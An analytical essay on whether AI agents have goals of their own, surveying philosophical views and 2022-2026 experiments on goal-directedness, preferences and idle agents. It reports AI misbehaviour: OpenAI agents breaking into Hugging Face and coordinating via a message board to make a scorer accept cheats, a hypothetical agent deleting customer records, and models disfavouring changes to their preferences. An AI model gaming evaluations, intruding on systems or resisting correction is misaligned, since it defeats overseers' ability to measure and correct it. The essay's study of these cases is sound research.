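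*When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, by contrast, classifies agents only by who has authority over them. The repair agent is delegated because it works under a mandate, an authorisation to act on the owner's behalf that the owner can revoke. A program that learns a game by playing against itself has no mandate and counts as autonomous. A human programmer contracted by the shop would also work under a mandate, although she can reconsider whether she wants to write software at all.

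The same paper points out that most current agents have little control over whether to act. It gives the example of a personal assistant that receives three messages at once. One is a critical warning from an important system at work, one is family chat about a school event, and one is an alert that the user hasn't moved for hours. The assistant has to decide what to mention now and what can wait, and the messages don't determine the order. This would require much more judgement than repairing a function. But the assistant would be judging what mattered to the user, so it could become very good at this without having any priorities of its own.

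### Does a goal need someone who cares?

The philosopher Tom Cochrane defends something close to the strict view in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026). He starts from Brentano's idea that every mental state is about something, and ends up doubting that AI agents have mental states at all. His argument comes to this:

1. To perceive or think about something is to perform a task, in order to achieve a goal.
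2. So a system has mental states only if it has goals of its own.
3. People set the goals that ultimately drive AI agents.
4. So AI agents don't have mental states.

Cochrane accepts that agents develop complex and unexpected sub-goals, but says these are meaningless apart from the aims people have set. He compares them to a footballer's goal of running past a defender, which makes no sense unless the player is also trying to score. By this standard, the repair agent's search for the faulty function has a point only because the owner wants the page fixed.

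The first step is doubtful as a claim about all mental states. Someone with an annoying tune in her head has a mental state about the tune, but she isn't performing a task. The second step also goes beyond what the football example supports. The example shows that a sub-goal needs a larger goal, but the larger goal might have come from someone else. A player's run past the defender still has a point even if he wants to win only because the club pays him to.

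Cochrane can answer that the player at least cares about the money, while the repair agent doesn't care about anything. Caring is central to his view. He thinks agents have goals in order to promote what they care about, and that living things can generate their own goals because their mental activity develops out of the processes that keep their bodies alive. Like Jaeger, he therefore needs the theory that goals come from self-maintenance. The hunger striker is a problem for him too, because the cause she cares about most is killing her.

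The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton begin *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) with a much less demanding idea of agency, the capacity to act upon the world and upon, or with, other agents. They say that AI development increasingly relies on systems that can exercise some degree of it. The repair agent can, since it changes the shop's code and works with the owner. Cochrane would accept that the code has changed, but he denies that the agent changed it in pursuit of a goal of its own. Chai and Railton's definition doesn't mention whose goal an agent is pursuing, so one can accept it and still agree with Cochrane about minds. They would disagree with him only about how to use the word "agent", and only if he insisted that nothing should be called an agent unless it cares about something.

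### Who is to blame

Suppose the repair goes wrong and the agent deletes the records of 3,000 orders. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* warns that if we say the agent acted freely, its developers will claim that the agent made the decision and they didn't. It calls this "algorithmic responsibility evasion".

List's view doesn't give the developers this excuse. He thinks free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, because a responsible agent must also be capable of moral thought. The repair agent could have deleted the records freely without being to blame, just as a fox can freely choose which hen to eat. Even if the agent were to blame, the developers might share the responsibility. But List has to accept that a more sophisticated machine could one day be responsible for what it did. He thinks corporations can have free will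 on similar grounds, and cites Kendy Hess's argument that they act freely and are morally responsible. Anyone who blames companies, and not just the people who run them, can't object to blaming a machine merely because it isn't alive.

In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela says that AI is getting closer to being an adult, and that developers pass on their own moral convictions when they tell it how to behave. He wants them to know enough moral philosophy to do this well. But the comparison with adulthood may weaken his case, because we usually blame parents less for what their children do as adults. Developers, unlike parents, can test thousands of copies of an agent before selling it and retrain it afterwards, which is a reason to hold them responsible for longer.

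*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* proposes that whoever holds a mandate over an agent answers for what it does. If nobody holds one, responsibility falls on the agent's current owner, meaning whoever keeps it running and can shut it down. The mandate holder and the owner may be different parties, as when one company operates an agent on behalf of another company's customer. Under this rule, somebody must always answer for the 3,000 orders, though that person may have done nothing wrong.

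The law often works this way already. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has always been more than a report of what is in someone's mind. Courts infer it, attribute one party's intent to another, and sometimes rely on fictions, because they use the concept to assign blame and manage risk. Gervais and Nay would treat AI systems as agents that aren't legal persons, and attribute the systems' conduct to human principals through existing doctrines, such as the one that makes employers liable for what their employees do at work. A court could then order compensation for the shop's customers without deciding whether the agent had a purpose of its own.

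Shea's and Cochrane's views also lead us to look for a person at fault, because they trace the agent's purposes to people. But nobody wanted the agent to delete the records, so we can't find that person by asking whose purpose the deletion served. We have to ask who was careless, as with Popa's robot toy.

### Whether it matters for its own sake

A being has moral standing if we owe it something for its own sake, and not just because of its value to someone else. This is different from responsibility, since a toddler has full moral standing and hardly any responsibility. If corporations are responsible for what they do, they may have responsibility without moral standing, because many people would say that nothing is good or bad for a company except through its effects on human beings.

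According to Dung, most philosophers think moral standing depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. List holds that free will doesn't require consciousness, so on his account a machine could have free will and feel nothing. If both views are right, we might have no moral obligations to such a machine, even though it has free will.

Other philosophers have suggested that some form of agency could give a being moral standing without consciousness. Dung doesn't commit himself to this, but he uses his five dimensions to work out which form that would be. The simplest kind of goal-directedness isn't enough, because a system can seek an outcome without the outcome mattering to it. Nor does a goal matter morally just because it is long-term, though planning might affect what we owe to a being, since death is bad partly because it frustrates long-term goals. Dung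 thinks reflection is a better candidate. If a being considers its interests and endorses them, it takes an attitude of care towards them, and perhaps they then matter morally.

If reflective endorsement gives a being moral standing, the capacity that makes it self-determining also gives us obligations to it. We would have no obligations on that basis to the repair agent if it merely carries out its instruction, but we might have some to an agent that could think about the instruction and refuse it. Endorsement can't be the only source of moral standing, though, because it is wrong to torture mice even though they don't reflect on their interests.

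Shea says that the contrast between imposed purposes and purposes of one's own matters for AI welfare. The contrast can't settle the question of moral standing by itself, because bacteria also have purposes of their own, and few people think we wrong bacteria by killing them. Cochrane's emphasis on caring gives him a more direct reason to deny that we owe AI agents anything, since nothing can go badly for a system that doesn't care how things go. But this reasoning depends on his claim that caring requires keeping a body alive. If a machine could care about something without a body to maintain, it might have a claim on us that his view would lead us to ignore.

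## Tests and observations, 2022 to 2026: what the behaviour of AI agents shows about their goals

Philosophers mostly agree on what the repair agent does, but they dispute how to describe it. Since 2022, computer scientists have tried to make parts of that dispute measurable, first with formal definitions and then with experiments on real language models. Few of those experiments were designed to find out where a goal came from.

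### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing what to do in each situation) if their actions had different effects on the world. The paper explains this test with the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock can work as well as a plug made for the purpose, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

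They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose 75% of the time and slides the other way 25% of the time. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, it has a 30% chance of getting the cheese. Now suppose we make the floor so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time. Choosing right would then get it the cheese only 30% of the time, so a mouse that wants the cheese and has learned about the floor will choose left.

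Kenton and colleagues apply the same test to a thermostat by imagining that someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would still turn the heater on whenever the room was cold, so by itself it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process pass the test together. Similarly, a program that learned by trial and error and has stopped learning generally won't adapt to a change, though its training process would have. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

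This fits the strict view, on which "the thermostat's goal" is shorthand for somebody else's goal. But a system can pass the test alone and still serve another person's plan, as Skinner's pigeons did. They would presumably have stopped pecking at the target if pecking had stopped bringing them grain. The repair agent is harder to classify, because the model inside it doesn't learn permanently as it works. It can still read a warning that running the tests now deletes customers' records, and stop running them. That would show it responds to the effects of its actions, but the goal of fixing the shop's software would still have come from the owner.

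### Scoring a goal against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's idea that we can attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. They measure how much it helps. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves either towards it or away. Someone who knows nothing about the mouse's goal can only give each move a probability of 0.5. Someone who assumes that it wants the cheese, but sometimes makes mistakes, can do better. The score is

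average of ln(probability predicted from the goal) − ln(probability by chance)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction from the goal gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the score is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

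A thermostat that always turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm would also score 0.69, the maximum, although a thermostat on its own fails Kenton and colleagues' test. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score, because its movements can be predicted perfectly from where the cheese is.

The result depends heavily on which variables the researcher includes. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic system is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would be uninformative. For a system that takes instructions, they recommend counting the instruction as part of what the goal depends on. The repair agent could then get a high score for doing whatever the owner typed, and would get the same score if it had written the instruction itself.

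They also prove that if a system can affect an outcome only by affecting something else first, its behaviour is at least as goal-directed towards that intermediate thing as towards the outcome. For example, if a student can influence whether she gets into medical school only through her exam marks, her behaviour will fit the theory that she wants high marks for their own sake at least as well as the theory that she wants to get into medical school. The score therefore can't always separate final goals from instrumental ones, which matters when people argue about what an AI agent was ultimately trying to achieve.

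### Ability and effort

An agent may miss its goal because it can't reach it or because it doesn't do all it can. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, with a typical error of about 10%. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately each model could measure a block when that was its only task. Suppose a model's accuracy should let it build towers averaging 17.2 centimetres, while random choices would average 15. If its towers average 16.1, its improvement over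 random choice is 1.1 centimetres out of an expected 2.2, so its score is 0.5.

In the spring of 2025, researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each version of each task 30 times. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. Urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

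Models have improved so much since then that these scores are weak evidence about today's agents. The method also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to give short answers and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring. A score of 0.5 might therefore mean the model pursued the assigned goal weakly, or that it was balancing that goal against one it had learned.

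### Preferences that nobody intended

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for learned goals by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 that included getting a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They then checked whether the choices were consistent. Preferences are inconsistent if they form a circle, as when a person prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Random choices would form a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns are circles. In the largest models, this happened less than 1% of the time.

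The same preferences partly predicted answers to open questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire. More than 60% of the time, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest. Some preferences were alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny such a preference if asked directly.

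Very probably, nobody at OpenAI assigned GPT-4o that preference. But as with the agent that learns to pass tests by any means, a preference nobody wanted isn't automatically the model's own. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences became more similar as the models got larger, and suspect this is because developers train them on much of the same text.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about futures in which their preferences had changed. Larger models had a stronger tendency to rank a future lower if it reversed one of their strong preferences. This resembles Omohundro and Bostrom's argument that a rational agent would protect its goals, but Mazeika and colleagues say it doesn't show that current models actively resist change. They propose retraining models to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. In a test case, they report, this changed a model's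 preferences in the direction they had chosen and reduced its political bias.

In the main follow-up, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the preferences motivate anything. They first repeated the earlier result with seven newer models. A ranking based on some of a model's choices predicted 94.4% of its other choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. In one version, if the model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome the model had ranked highly. In the other, the outcome was one it had ranked low. A panel of other language models compared the two entries without knowing which was which.

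| What differed between the prompts | How often the first entry beat the second, leaving out ties |
|---|---|
| A favoured outcome against a disfavoured one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to work hard against no appeal | 76.8% |
| A harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The models could have written better, since they did when asked, but the outcomes they had ranked highest had no detectable effect on their work. In Anscombe's terms, these preferences aren't much like the customer's shopping list, because the models don't try harder to make the world match them.

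This is good evidence against treating consistent answers as proof of strong desires, but it doesn't show that the models have no goals. A conscientious translator also does equally good work whichever charity benefits, and training may have made the models similarly conscientious. The models did do worse work for harmful causes, so some consequences affect what they do. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and which requests they refused.

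Researchers can also avoid relying on models' answers alone by making them carry out the tasks they choose, as *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) did with 20 models. The models had similar preferences and, when choosing among questions, favoured explaining concepts and troubleshooting. However, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' economic choices change with how researchers present the options, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) finds that the gap between what models say they prefer and what they choose depends on how researchers elicit the preferences.

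### Agents with nothing to do

If agents have goals of their own, these might show up when nobody gives them a task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, telling each agent in the prompt that it had no task and could do what it wanted. The agent could save memories and send messages to a human operator. It worked in ten cycles, and the notes it wrote at the end of one cycle were given to it at the start of the next.

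In seven of the 18 runs, the agent gave itself a project. One agent using OpenAI's o3 read up on ant colonies, designed a route-finding method that marked bad paths as well as good ones, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, but found four bugs by working through the code step by step. In four runs, the agent did experiments on itself. One using Gemini wrongly predicted what it would do first in the next cycle. In the other seven runs, the agent mostly philosophised about its own nature.

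What the agents did depended largely on the model. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Szeider thinks the likely explanation is training on human text, not self-awareness. The consistency within each model supports him, as does the fact that no agent asked for more abilities or tried to continue after its session. The prompt also wasn't entirely neutral. It described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and included an instruction to choose what to explore, which is close to an instruction to find a project.

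A goal that comes from training may still be the agent's own if the agent can question what it has learned, just as a person's goals may be their own after a strict upbringing. Szeider's o3 agent revised its method several times, but nothing in his account suggests that it questioned whether to have a project. The Gemini agent did ask the operator what it was for, and the operator told it to come up with its own goals.

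Agents in more ordinary surroundings often do very little. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, put ten models, many of them small, into simulated public-service offices. The files contained budgets, staffing tables and unfinished business, such as reviews awaiting a decision. Given an open-ended prompt like "Do what you want", the agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. In 80.3% they wrote no files and carried on until they ran out of turns or time, often rereading the same records. When asked for a short summary of the files, they produced something in 86.0% of runs.

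In about a third of the open-ended runs, the agent said it needed an instruction. It might have had no goal of its own, but developers might also have trained it to wait, as an ambitious new employee may wait for orders. The prompt can also make an agent wait. *OpenLife* (2026) describes agents that lived on a chat server and rarely started anything themselves. Their default instructions had included the sentence "You have no independent goals". Removing that sentence, along with other changes, made the agents more active, but their activity still didn't sustain itself.

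Not all models are so passive. When Kozachek and Srivastava told agents to look at the files and see what needed doing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on some of the unfinished tasks in 87% of its runs. Nine other models did so in 3.1% of theirs. Claude showed much more initiative, but the prompt had told all the models to look for work, and Claude was looking for what the office needed.

### What the Hugging Face agents were after

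In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* described their aim, following OpenAI's account, as stealing the test's solutions. The evaluator METR later sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive was apparently to learn how the test was scored. In a summary with the same title, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, describes how the agents worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept cheats.

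The agents may have been pursuing an assigned goal by bad means. They had a test to do well on, and knowing how the scoring worked would help. The National's *No, AI does not have 'free will'* (2026) takes this view, but it goes too far in presenting the break-in as an example of systems behaving exactly as people had designed them to. OpenAI wanted to know how well the agents could solve the problems, and tricking the scorer defeats that purpose.

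The opposite reading is that something new had appeared. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes agents doing "absurd-maximizing things we didn't train them to do" in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used a shared message board, and about 700 had joined the attack, which nobody had asked for. But unexpected behaviour can serve a familiar goal, just as a burglar who invents a new way of opening safes still wants the money.

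Fourie describes both the instrumental goals that an imposed end requires and goal-like behaviour that the end doesn't require, which results from how training, users' instructions and computer systems happen to combine. The agents' interest in the scorer looks like the first kind, and their message board may be closer to the second.

The agents had most likely learned in training to pursue high scores, much as the repair agent might learn to pass tests by any means. Shea wouldn't count that as a purpose of their own. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem explains why this is hard to confirm. If the agents could raise their scores only through the scoring system, their behaviour would fit an interest in that system for its own sake at least as well as an interest in the score. Researchers could also test this by telling similar agents that nobody will score their work. If those agents lose interest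 in the scoring system, they wanted to understand it as a means to a high score.

The agents' own explanations can help, but they aren't decisive. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so even the written record of what an agent did may be false.

One agent noticed what another was doing, called it malicious and refused to take part, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of the report. The assigned goal explains this refusal less well than it explains the attack, since joining might have helped the agent do well on the test. The agent seems to have acted on some other principle, probably learned in training. As with the repair agent that refuses to help a dishonest shop, it is unclear whether the principle was the agent's own.

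### Whom people see as the cause

Ordinary people have to judge such cases without a theory of goals. In experiments for *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado gave people stories in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts. They varied how much the AI had decided for itself and asked participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how much the AI and its user had caused the loss. About 160 people took part in the main comparison, and each read one version.

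| What the AI decided | The AI as a cause | The user as a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the user told it to make money by hacking | 62 | 82 |
| The means; the user only told it to make money | 80 | 51 |
| The goal and the means; it wanted money to gain influence | 78 | 48 |

People treated the AI as the main cause once it had chosen the crime, and whether it had also chosen the goal made no significant difference. This is surprising if we expect people to care about self-determination, because the AI set its own goal only in the last version. Participants may have been responding to its choice of the crime, which it made in both of the last two versions. The experiments can't separate agency from autonomy, because Carro and Lagnado increased both together and use the two terms almost interchangeably.

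They also swapped the roles. When an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack the accounts, participants rated the person at about 92 and the AI below 30. When the AI ordered the hacking and the person only carried it out, participants still saw the person as the main cause, rating the person at about 84 and the AI at 56. An AI that follows orders apparently seems less responsible than a human who does the same, perhaps because people assume a human could have refused. In another experiment, adding a careless developer to the story reduced the ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI. These findings show how people assign causes and blame, which may matter in court, but they aren't evidence about what AI systems want.

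### Assigned, learned and self-revised goals

Researchers can learn more about where an agent's goal came from by changing one thing at a time. Suppose the repair agent is trying to make the shop's tests pass.

| What changes | If the owner assigned the goal | If the agent learned it in training | If the agent can revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction | The goal changes | The goal persists | Depends on its reasons |
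| The training, but not the instruction | The goal mostly persists | The goal changes | Depends on what it has learned to value |
| The reasons for the goal, but neither of the others | The goal persists | The goal persists | The goal changes if the reasons are good enough |

The last row is the most informative about self-determination and the hardest to test. An agent given an argument for dropping its goal may simply treat it as a new instruction. To check for this, we could compare a good argument with a bad one that is equally long and insistent. If the agent gives up the goal in 90 of 100 runs after the good argument and in 88 of 100 after the bad one, it is probably yielding to pressure. If the figures are 90 and 5, it is responding to the reasons. One run wouldn't be enough, because sampling randomness alone could make an agent change course.

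Even figures of 90 and 5 would leave two doubts. First, the agent may have dropped an instrumental goal because it learned that the goal didn't serve a deeper one, such as pleasing the owner. Researchers could test for this by choosing reasons that also count against the deeper goal. Second, training may have taught the agent which reasons to accept, though upbringing does that for people too.

Evidence from inside the system could help with the first doubt. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes, simple programs that read information from a network's internal activity, to predict a model's preferences. The probes worked better on larger models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines probes for information about goals with tests of behaviour, because an agent may fail at a task for lack of ability rather than lack of a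 goal. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise them. If researchers could find the stored goal, they could check whether a good argument changed it or only the agent's next action.

They would also need to see whether the change lasted. A person who decides to leave medicine usually remembers the decision the next day. An agent that starts each job with the same model and an empty memory would in effect forget its decision and go back to its old goal, however good its reasons for changing it had been.
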